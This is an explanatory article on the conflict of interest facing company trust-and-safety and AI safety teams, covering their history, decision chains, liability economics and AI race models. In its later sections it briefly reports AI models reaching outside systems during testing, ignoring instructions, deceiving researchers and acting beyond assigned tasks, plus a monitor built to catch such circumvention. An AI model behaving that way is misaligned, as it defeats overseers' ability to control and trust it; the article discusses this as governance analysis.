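# Conflicts of interest in company-run trust and safety and AI safety teams

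## Company safety teams and the conflict of interest they face

A trust and safety team writes and enforces an online platform's rules against fraud, abuse, exploitation and other harm to users. Facebook, TikTok, eBay and Airbnb all have one. An AI safety team tests an AI lab's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, builds safeguards and advises on release. A lab can need both kinds of team. In *An Introduction to Trust and Safety*, Stamos (2026) shows Stanford students several job advertisements, including one from OpenAI for someone to investigate fraud and abuse on its platform.

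Companies pay their trust and safety and AI safety teams, set the teams' limits and decide what they may publish. The companies also want revenue and would rather avoid lawsuits and new regulation. This gives safety staff a conflict of interest. People who have worked in these teams or studied them disagree about how much harm it does and how to fix it.

### What the teams do

Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn's *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook for the Stanford course, distinguishes trust and safety from computer security. A hacker who extracts private records from a database has broken the system, but when someone sends a threat through a messaging app, the app is working as its engineers intended. Trust and safety work therefore often conflicts with the product, because preventing harm may well require making ordinary use slower or less open.

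More than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide, according to *Advancing Trust & Safety* (Evans, 2025), a report by a former TikTok employee for the children's rights group 5Rights. Most are content moderators, who apply the rules to individual posts and have very little influence on company strategy. A much smaller group at headquarters writes the rules, settles hard cases, builds detection software, deals with the police and advises on new products. The conflict of interest matters most for this group because its advice can go against the company's commercial interests.

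AI safety staff study the model as well as the people using it. For example, they might test whether a new model could help an attacker break into computer networks, then work out what safeguards it needs before customers get it.

### Where the teams came from

Trust and safety began at eBay, where strangers sent money and goods to one another and some of them cheated. The company was using the phrase in its publicity by 1999. *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”* (Guarna, 2026) uses internal and public company documents to trace how the department developed as eBay grew from a start-up into a listed multinational. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had wanted users to police each other, but its later chief executive, Meg Whitman, wanted a centrally regulated marketplace. Guarna argues that describing company control as user protection made it acceptable to people who had come for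 the community. So the work served a business purpose from the beginning. This caused fairly little conflict at eBay, because the victim of a fraud was usually also a customer whom the company wanted to keep.

Social media companies were in a less comfortable position, because their revenue came from advertisers rather than users. US law also left them mostly free to decide what to moderate. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, shields platforms from most liability for what users post and lets them remove it. Danielle Citron, a law professor who advised several platforms, recalled in an interview for *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025) that Twitter had two people working on spam and abuse in 2009. Platforms began to invest serious money around 2014, after a harassment campaign against women in gaming and the theft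 of celebrities' nude photographs, when advertisers objected to seeing their adverts next to rape threats. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the middle of the decade the biggest platforms had hundreds of trust and safety employees and thousands of contractors.

Jeff Allen, who worked on Facebook's integrity teams (another name for trust and safety), told Jackson that this history looks more reactive from outside than it felt from inside. Some employees usually saw a problem early, he said, but they "can't get attention within the company until something external happens". Maxim, Parecki and Cornett similarly report in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* that executives at Zoom and the other companies they spoke to start such a team after something bad has happened. These accounts are insiders' recollections, but they agree across several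 companies.

Since 2022, many platforms have cut their safety teams. Citron and Waldman think the field is changing rather than collapsing, as compliance paperwork replaces the broader effort to make platforms healthy.

AI safety teams grew out of research rather than user complaints. In June 2016 scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), described the paper as an attempt to ground a speculative debate in real machine learning. An earlier paper, by Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had covered how to interrupt AI systems safely. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a think tank, welcomed the industry's interest. The teams' job changed once labs had products to sell. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that in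 December 2023 OpenAI set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group to assess catastrophic risks and advise on limits to development and release. Following advice to hold back a model can cost a lab far more than publishing a research paper.

### From detection to decision

Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and colleagues use an imaginary social media company, SnickSnack, to show how a well-run organisation should handle a potential harm. They say that real companies often fall short of this standard. SnickSnack's head of product decides to add short videos. When the product manager registers the project, several teams review it, and the safety staff realise that people who sell access to exploited children could advertise in the new format. Existing tools cannot detect such advertisements in video. The safety staff write new guidance, train thousands of reviewers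 and start on detection software that they know will not be good enough in time. They do not feel ready, but the chief executive wants the launch to coincide with a quarterly investor call, and it goes ahead. At this step the safety team can advise and prepare, but only the chief executive can block the launch.

The team has real power in the next stage, detection. During a routine quality check, a manager notices a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts posting similar videos of children dancing, none of which quite breaks the rules. An investigator finds that the accounts all came from one phone. With her manager's permission, she reads the owner's private messages, which include a price for meeting a child. A company lawyer makes the report that US law requires and contacts the FBI, and the investigator disables the accounts. Nobody in product or public affairs has to agree to any of this,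 and SnickSnack loses nothing by it.

The safety team's analysts can next try to measure how common this kind of abuse is and whether the product makes it easier, but only with the data and staff time that management allows them. Evans reports that companies rarely prioritize a problem for which they have no metric, and cites Arturo Béjar, an Instagram whistleblower, who says that some of Meta's teams could not do the research they wanted. Whoever controls the data can therefore keep a problem from being addressed at this stage without rejecting a proposal.

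At SnickSnack a researcher eventually writes an internal presentation that recommends serious changes to enforcement and new detection software. The relevant teams add tasks to their long-term plans, and there the textbook case ends. In a real company the proposed fix now has to get past several other departments:

- Product managers control the engineers' time and the launch schedule, so they can refuse a fix or leave it waiting. Stamos writes that at Facebook a group of little-known product leaders, and not the chief operating officer, held the most power after Mark Zuckerberg.
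- Lawyers advise on what the fix, and the written evidence for it, would do to the company's legal exposure. They may have no formal veto, though executives will not lightly overrule them.
- The public affairs team, which manages relations with governments, regulators and the press, can object that a change will anger politicians. Evans quotes the whistleblower Frances Haugen, who said that at Facebook one executive was responsible both for keeping politicians happy and for defining harmful content. At Twitter those jobs reported separately to the chief executive.

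If these departments disagree, or the fix is expensive, the decision passes to more senior managers. Research for the UK government, which Evans cites, found that trust and safety staff at large platforms consistently needed approval from senior directors, vice-presidents or top executives. The chief executive holds the final veto, subject to a board that may know little. Stamos recalls that Facebook's directors first heard of a six-month investigation into Russian accounts hours before the public did.

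Finally, management decides whether anyone outside the company will read the SnickSnack presentation, which is internal. Platforms do publish transparency reports, but when Evans looked at the latest ones from YouTube, TikTok, X and Snap, they all concentrated on content removal and had no figures on, for example, recommendation systems or time spent on the platform.

AI labs have written down more of this decision chain in advance. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and safeguards must then be in place during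 development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that this committee can delay a launch.

The safety group therefore advises, as trust and safety teams do at platforms, while executives and the board hold the veto. Executives do not always choose speed. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause came after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing.

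### What a conflict of interest is

In professional ethics, a conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest could bias a judgement meant to serve a primary one, whether or not it does. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict when prescribing that company's drug, even if it is the right drug for every patient. A safety team can therefore have a conflict without having done anything wrong, and its members' honesty does not remove the conflict. Evans adds that even a conflict with no practical effect undermines trust. This seems right, because an outsider who hears that a product is safe enough cannot easily tell a sincere judgement from a convenient one.

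The definition fits safety teams a little awkwardly because it depends on everyone knowing which interest is primary. For doctors, a professional code settles this, but trust and safety staff have no such code. Their job description is to make the service safer for users, while as employees they must act in the company's best interests, as the chief executive and board define them. One could say that a safety employee who puts the company first is doing the job. Evans proposes that the profession adopt a code that puts society and users first, so that staff can cite it when they refuse.

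### Individuals, teams and companies

The conflict exists at three levels, and arguments about it often go wrong by mixing them up.

Individual employees have pay, promotion and perhaps shares at stake. Some trust and safety staff can join share schemes, so they gain when growth pushes up the share price. Evans suggests replacing these schemes with ones of equal value that reward safety. In UK research that Evans cites, moderators had unmanageable daily targets for reviewing videos, and the resulting mistakes hurt their bonuses and careers.

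A safety team depends on its budget and on whom it reports to. *How do Tech Companies Work* (Stamos, 2026) tells students that many executives see trust and safety as a "cost center" because it disables adverts, blocks accounts and slows development. *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, from TSPA, the field's professional association, compares reporting lines. Reporting to the chief executive signals that safety is a priority. Under the chief operating officer, safety may give way when it conflicts with revenue, while a team under the chief legal officer may concentrate on compliance and have little say over new products. Some companies have no central team and put safety staff inside each business unit, where they are closer to design decisions but answer to someone whose targets may be growth and profit. A central team is more independent, but other departments can respond by leaving it out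 of discussions. TSPA describes these as tendencies and gives no data on how often each occurs.

The company has to consider revenue, legal liability and regulation, and its directors owe a fiduciary duty to the corporation and its shareholders. Some of the harm its products do is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the company and does not appear in the company's accounts. If a child is abused through SnickSnack, the child and the family suffer terribly, but the abuse might never affect SnickSnack's financial results.

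Addressing a conflict of interest at one level can leave conflicts at other levels in place. Taking shares away from safety staff doesn't change the company's control over their budget, and giving them direct access to the chief executive helps only to the extent that the chief executive is willing to give up revenue.

### Four positions

Much of the disagreement is about who should set and enforce the rules. Under self-governance, a company or industry sets, checks and enforces its own safety rules, and no outside body can compel it. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry group with its own best practices, defends flexibility, arguing that services face different risks and that rigid rules could backfire. Under co-regulation, the law sets duties that a public authority can enforce, and companies work out much of the detail themselves. AI labs are moving some way towards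 co-regulation. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit a new California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Some critics hold that the conflict comes from the way companies make money and would remain even if the staff or chief executive changed. Citron and Waldman lean this way. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving*, they write that trust and safety practices developed in response to corporate needs, "not necessarily in line with the public interest."

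Many practitioners reply that safety serves companies' own interests, because users and advertisers leave dangerous platforms. "It is a profit enabler," one told researchers in a study discussed in the Tech Policy Press article *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*. The article argues that this view overestimates the field's influence, citing Elon Musk, who slashed Twitter's safety teams despite the fall in revenue that followed.

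Others accept that ordinary companies have this conflict of interest but think a different corporate structure can fix it. For example, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. They hope directors with this duty will support their safety staff even when doing so is expensive.

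The remaining position is that the only effective checks come from outside the company, from regulators, courts, independent auditors and professional bodies with the power to punish. Evans comes close to this position, though the report also recommends that companies give their safety staff the right to delay or withdraw a product.

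## The argument that company incentives diverge from public safety

Critics who trace the conflict to how companies make money study different products but make similar arguments. Citron and Waldman, who write about social media, argue that US tech companies spent decades resisting laws that would have held them accountable for abuse by their users, and pointed to their content moderation and safety teams while doing so. If that is right, a safety team is useful to its employer just by existing, even if the company ignores its advice.

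*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about AI labs. It describes a "structural misalignment" between profit and rigorous research on AI products already in use, because the findings may put off customers or attract regulators. The researchers sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. The share was only 6% at the universities, which don't sell chatbots, so the profit motive alone can't explain most of the neglect. Part of the universities' shortfall may still be due to the companies, which hold the usage data that outside researchers would need.

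People who know the platforms from inside give more direct accounts. Citron told Jackson about a sociologist at Facebook whose team found that abusive users stopped when the company told them what they had done wrong. By her account, management replied that this was "too expensive", and he left. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 content moderation professionals from industry and civil society, and concluded that business incentives conflict with user safety and leave it chronically underfunded. The sample is small, and staff in most departments think theirs deserves more money, but the complaint matches what the outside critics expect.

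None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but together they rely on four premises:

1. A company decides how much to spend on safety mainly by asking what the spending will do for the company.
2. Some of the harm from its products falls on people who cannot make the company pay for it.
3. Some available safety measures would cost the company more than they save it, but less than they save everyone.
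4. Safety staff cannot adopt those measures, or publish the evidence for them, unless executives who answer for the company's finances agree.

The conclusion is that the company will adopt too few safety measures, and outsiders will know too little about the ones it rejected, even if everyone on the safety team is honest and competent.

### A $50 million fix

Suppose a platform can spend $50 million on detection software that would prevent $400 million of expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Buying the software would leave society $350 million better off. The platform, however, bears only a share of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Call that share *s*. A platform that cares only about its own finances buys the software when

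*s* × $400 million > $50 million, or *s* > 12.5%.

If the platform bears 10% of the harm and the other 90% is an externality, it would have to spend $50 million to save itself $40 million, so it declines.

The threshold also depends on how the software affects revenue. If it drives away fraudulent advertisers who were paying the platform $20 million, the total cost rises to $70 million and *s* has to exceed 17.5%. If it instead attracts new users worth $30 million, the net cost falls to $20 million and *s* only has to exceed 5%.

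*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) examines what gives a platform a financial reason to prevent harm. A lot depends on whether the victim is a user. A user who gets hurt can leave, and the platform then loses some advertising revenue. If a stranger posts a fake sex video of a woman who has no account, she can't put that pressure on the platform, so it has almost no financial reason to prevent the harm unless a court or an advertiser steps in.

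The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have used this kind of market pressure to argue that product liability adds little to safety, since buyers will pay more for safer products anyway. Amazon has quoted their article in court. Spier and Van Loo accept the reasoning for familiar products and well-informed buyers, but think it fits platforms badly. Users cannot see how well a platform screens out criminals. They may also find it hard to leave. Spier and Van Loo cite the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who attributed about 30% of social media use to self-control problems. Informing users perfectly would not fully solve the problem, because a company tries hardest to please people who are undecided about joining. If those people care less about safety than committed users do, the company will provide too little of it.

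Market power lowers *s* further. O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025), in *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs*, point out that if Coca-Cola stopped testing its drinks, customers would switch to Pepsi, but an unhappy user of a dominant platform may have no rival to switch to. This is less true for people who use Instagram and TikTok interchangeably than for someone whose whole family is on Facebook.

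The law can change *s* directly, and copyright suggests how much this matters. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, and under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 a platform can be liable for a pirated film if it knew about the film and left it up. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube, which Google owns, took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated. Yet Citron told Jackson that Google was the hardest company to persuade to act on cyberstalking and on intimate images posted without consent. Software can match a copy of a film more easily than it can recognise a stalker, but liability probably explains some of the difference. Many commentators also think that platforms now remove lawful material to be safe under the copyright law, since a company that is liable for leaving material up but not for wrongly removing it will remove too much.

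### When the harm is larger than the company

Raising *s* by law works only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is 0.1% × $2 trillion = $2 billion, so a $500 million fix that removes the risk is worth buying. But even if courts would hold the company liable for all of the harm, a company worth $200 billion can lose at most $200 billion. Its expected loss is 0.1% × $200 billion = $200 million, so it rejects the fix. Its *s* cannot rise above 10%, and the fix would be worth buying only if *s* were above 25%, which would require the company to be worth more than $500 billion.

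In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzes the general case of a judgment-proof defendant, one who cannot pay everything the court awards. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as costing $30,000. His corporate example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. Because the utility can lose no more than its assets, it may build a plant that it ought not to build and then spend too little on running it safely.

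A company's incentive to prevent harm also depends on the form of liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a $150 million fix would halve the risk from the AI model. Under strict liability, the fix would save the $200 billion company only $100 million, half of its $200 million expected loss, so the company would refuse to install it. Under negligence, if the law requires the fix, a company that installs it owes nothing even if disaster strikes. The company would therefore save the full $200 million and install the fix. Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence for this reason. However, a court has to know what proper care would have been, and experts may not agree on that for a new kind of AI model.

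Shavell also considers several remedies. If a company must buy full insurance, its premium will reflect the whole expected harm, including the part it could not pay itself. But if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is, insurance removes the company's reason to be careful. The government could instead bar companies with too few assets from the activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude some companies that ought to take part, such as one that could easily cover the expected harm but not the worst case. Direct safety regulation avoids both problems, but it depends on the regulator knowing what to require.

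*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that under certain conditions, limited assets lead to too much care rather than too little. One possible reason is that victims cannot claim money the company has spent on care, so the company is partly spending what it would have lost anyway. In the example above, this effect is worth only 0.1% × $500 million, or $500,000, which is far too little to change the company's decision.

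### How the incentive reaches a safety team

Safety staff rarely see a calculation like these. They meet the incentive through lost revenue, legal exposure, politics and competition.

Spier and Van Loo explain that bad actors bring in revenue because they look at adverts like everyone else and their provocative posts keep other people on the site for longer. Some are also advertisers who pay the platform directly, and Meta's internal documents on scam advertising put figures on the trade-off between this revenue and user safety. The kind of cost a safety measure brings also matters. O'Grady and Scott Morton distinguish measures whose cost barely changes with the number of users, such as software, from those whose cost grows with every user, such as human review. For a platform with three billion users, an extra ten cents per user each year comes to $300 million. Platforms are therefore likely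 to prefer automated tools even where people would do the job better.

Facebook's German operation suggests that the law can change this preference. Nazi content is illegal in Germany, platforms that carry it face large fines, and Facebook had more than 1,000 moderators for its German site. O'Grady and Scott Morton calculate that this was about seven times as many per user as in the rest of the world. Their figures of 43 million German users, roughly three billion users overall and 15,000 moderators give a ratio closer to five, which is still a large difference.

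Learning about a harm can also cost a company money. If the platform in the $50 million example has never studied the harm, victims would struggle to prove much in court, so *s* is 5% and the platform expects to lose $20 million. If its researchers document the harm, lawyers can obtain the documents, and *s* rises to 30%, or an expected loss of $120 million. The platform would then rather buy the fix for $50 million. The study saves the public $400 million of harm but leaves the platform $30 million worse off, so a company that thinks only of its finances will not commission it.

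Copyright law gives platforms an incentive to avoid learning about infringement, because their liability depends partly on what they knew. Strauss and colleagues see a similar danger for AI labs, which could expose themselves to lawsuits by releasing records of how their deployed systems behave. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and a federal appeals court confirmed in a copyright case against YouTube that this doctrine still applied. Deliberate ignorance would be harder to show if a company had simply assigned its researchers to other work.

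Politics affects *s* before any law passes. Regulation would make the company bear more of the harm, so the company profits from preventing it, and O'Grady and Scott Morton regard resistance to regulation as part of the platforms' business model. They compare platforms to the car industry. In the 1950s only 2% of Ford's customers paid the extra $27 for lap belts, and in the 1980s carmakers were still lobbying against compulsory safety features, which they called costly and not very effective. A company that wants to prevent regulation has a reason to fund safety work it can show to legislators, and to dislike findings that would help them write a law.

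A company also has a reason to drop safety work that politicians in power dislike. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its third-party fact-checking, which O'Grady and Scott Morton interpret as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. Meta described the change as a move towards more speech and fewer mistakes. Political pressure can also help a safety team, though the incentive to please politicians favours safety only while politicians want it. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, credits social pressure and the threat of regulation with supporting many of the field's most important achievements.

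### The race between firms

O'Grady and Scott Morton blame poor safety on weak competition, while writers on AI labs tend to blame strong competition. Both can be right, because competition rewards what customers notice. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous switch to a safer rival, but when the danger is hidden or falls on someone else, the company that skips precautions gets ahead.

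*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model by Armstrong and colleagues that treats AI development as a race. Each firm can give up some safety for a better chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to do the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Two labs are competing for a market worth $100 billion, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time. A careful lab is perfectly safe, but a fast lab has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the market for both. The expected payoffs, in billions of dollars with lab A's first, are:

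| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **Lab A fast** | 72, 18 | 40.5, 40.5 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 72 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If lab B is fast, lab A gets 40.5 by going fast and 18 by being careful. So lab A goes fast whatever lab B does, and lab B does the same for the same reason. Each gets 40.5 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 19%. The table doesn't include the losses of anyone outside the two labs.

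A higher risk of disaster changes the result. If *r* is the chance that a fast lab causes a disaster, going fast against a careful rival is worth (1 − *r*) × 80. This falls below 50, the payoff from also being careful, once *r* exceeds 37.5%. Between 37.5% and 60%, each lab does best by copying the other, so both might go fast or both might be careful. Above 60%, each lab does best by being careful whatever the other does.

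In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same pattern in a much richer model, in which two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities, because one can build up a lead before its rival responds. The result is a serious challenge to the idea that competing labs must race. But it offers the public limited reassurance, because the firms in the model care about a disaster only for its effect on their own profits. In the example above, both labs would still race if each had a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

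Some of the evidence is experimental. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race over an unknown number of rounds. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but unsafe choices add to the risk that the winner suffers a setback at the end. In a similar idealised race with human participants, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in an experiment aren't running a company, so these results support the race argument's claims about psychology more than its predictions about any particular lab.

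Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. Each lab wants to win the market, and each bears only part of the danger its speed adds for all the labs. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Competition for the market accounts for about two-thirds of the resulting difference in the chance of catastrophe, or less than half if the technology is less dangerous to begin with. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

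These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at full speed. The common rule also maximises only the labs' payoffs, so it ignores both the public's losses and customers' gains from faster progress. Gan draws one practical conclusion that doesn't depend much on the exact figures. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Audits might make each lab safer, but they wouldn't reduce what a lab gains from going faster.

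### Testing the premises

The arithmetic in these models is simple, and the disagreement is about whether the premises are true of a given company and harm.

Waldman told Jackson that blaming the decline of trust and safety on its cost is "pretty superficial", because organisations also work in ways that have little to do with money. For example, a team funded by four departments has to beg four people for its budget, and a legal requirement changes a little at each step from lawyers to product managers to engineers. A company could therefore neglect safety even when doing so loses it money, so the externality model may be too optimistic about companies. It may also be too pessimistic, since some executives care about more than profit. Citron credits Jack Dorsey, Twitter's former chief executive, with giving the company's top lawyer the power to pursue healthier conversation across its products.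 But such commitments can gradually erode under market pressure, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift".

The externality ranges from small in most eBay frauds to large when the victim has never used the product. The executive veto matters more for launches than for closing a criminal's account.

The hardest premise to check is that companies reject safety measures worth more to the public than they cost. A platform that refuses to spend $50 million to prevent $30 million of harm has made the right decision for society as a whole, but outsiders see only the refusal. A refusal therefore proves little without estimates of both the cost and the harm the measure would prevent.

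A large safety budget does not refute the argument, which predicts too little safety rather than none. A company that bears 10% of the harm will still buy every measure that costs less than a tenth of the harm it prevents. If its share of the harm rises, for example because of a scandal, it will buy more. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook employee, told Jackson that after the revelations about Russian interference in the 2016 US election, Facebook had every product team set up its own integrity team, and that the company "really took it seriously". In early 2021 Facebook reorganised its civic integrity team and told roughly half the members that there were no more integrity jobs for them. The argument predicts this pattern if the scandal raised Facebook's expected losses for only a few years. The same pattern would appear if the extra staff had stopped finding problems worth fixing, but Allen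 plainly doesn't believe that, since he says they never had the impact they needed.

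## The argument that companies have their own reasons to be safe

Facebook's hiring after the 2016 election also supports the argument that companies have their own reasons to be safe. No US law required the company to build integrity teams, but it built them once a scandal had made neglect damaging to the company. Carozza and Nossel (2025) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that scandals over election interference, mental health and genocide forced platforms across the industry to take safety more seriously, and that automated systems now remove incitement and fraud more accurately. Even X, whose owner Elon Musk calls himself a free speech absolutist, still removes child exploitation and harassment. Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, so they have some stake in this account. They also concede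 that platforms prefer as few restraints as they can get away with.

In the earlier example, even a platform that cares only about profit would buy the $50 million fix if it bore more than 12.5% of the harm. Defenders of self-governance think companies usually bear more of the harm than critics assume, or that fixes bring in enough business to pay for themselves.

### Advertisers, customers, courts and staff

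On 5 October 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen told a Senate committee that Facebook put profit before its users' safety. Mark Zuckerberg replied within hours (McGregor, *Mark Zuckerberg says he's 'proud of everything' Facebook does*, 2021). He called the idea that Facebook pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical", saying that the company makes its money from advertising and advertisers don't want their adverts beside such content. "The moral, business and product incentives all point in the opposite direction," he wrote (ABC News, 2021). He also cited a change to News Feed that showed people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. He said Facebook made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, because research suggested it was better for them (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*).

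The argument that safety is profitable is in tension with the argument that Facebook chose safety when it was unprofitable. The first has some historical support, since advertisers' complaints helped to start serious investment in trust and safety around 2014. But advertisers mostly care about what appears next to their adverts. They can't see private messages, and they have little reason to object to a cheerful video that keeps a 14-year-old awake until 3 a.m. The News Feed change is weaker evidence for the second than Zuckerberg suggests, because Facebook may have expected happier users to stay for more years.

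AI labs can make a stronger version of the argument, because many of their customers are businesses that need a model to do what they ask. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. A bank could not give such a model access to its customers' accounts, whatever the bank thought about AI risk, so a lab's sales staff and safety staff would both want these problems fixed.

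The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, gives companies some credit for safe choices that also suit them. He argues that selfish incentives help in such cases, but that this doesn't mean the system works, and that a company that won't act even when it would give up little is unlikely to act when it would give up more. Acting safely hurts a company's business most when customers don't mind the danger. A bank that uses a model loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, and a security firm may well pay extra for a model that is good at hacking.

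A company's incentive to be safe also depends on who is paying. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to label the adverts and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig feared that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). If she is right, pressure from business customers will do less to protect people who use ChatGPT for free.

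Courts may put more pressure on AI labs than they have on social media companies. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree Section 230 will not protect chatbots, because the company's own model produces the text. The family of a 14-year-old who killed himself sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, and the company responded with a free-speech defence. A Minnesota solar contractor sued over false AI-written claims about his business. A victim can bring a case like the contractor's without ever having been a customer.

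Staff can punish a company faster than a court can, by quitting. When OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of the company's researchers would have left without the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several who had already gone, including the head of safety systems. Freedman also warned that market pressure would help determine how long the caution lasted. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Fortune (2026). This shows how narrow the pause was, though it didn't break a promise, because the pause had never covered all training.

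### Learning from gradual release

Companies also have practical advantages over any outside body. They hold the usage records, employ the people who understand the product and can switch it off the same day. The SnickSnack investigator needed only her manager's permission to read a suspect's messages, while a regulator at that point would probably still have been requesting the data. Critics can accept all of this, because they object to how companies choose to use these advantages.

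OpenAI has built a general theory of safety on them, which it calls iterative deployment. The reasoning is that no one can learn how a model behaves in use without using it, so a lab should begin with a small release and widen it as problems come to light. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one cycle, with a model built to work alone for long periods:

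1. OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff monitored access to the model.
2. They saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.
3. Researchers turned those failures into new tests and trained the model to keep hold of its instructions for longer.
4. They added a monitor that reviews the whole run of the model's actions, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve.
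5. They replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, to see whether the new safeguards caught it.
6. OpenAI restored limited access.

The new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is the company's own account, based on a small number of replays, and the model might not have repeated its original behaviour even without the new safeguards. Still, it is an example of a lab stopping, fixing something and starting again without an outsider forcing it to.

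OpenAI took a similar approach with customers. Before the launch of Astra, its next model, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's strongest hacking abilities. When Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and said OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections.

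The method depends on being able to withdraw a release. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed a model that anyone could have downloaded. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can keep running the model whatever the lab later discovers.

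### A race to the top

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, has long pitched itself as more responsible than the other leading labs (Fortune, 2026). It answers the worry about competition with what it calls a "race to the top". The idea is that when one leading lab adopts a good safety practice, customers, recruits and politicians press its rivals to do the same. A cautious lab that refused to compete would not have this influence.

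Anthropic plausibly prompted its competitors to adopt safety policies. It published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The British government was also asking labs for such policies in autumn 2023, so Anthropic was not the only influence.

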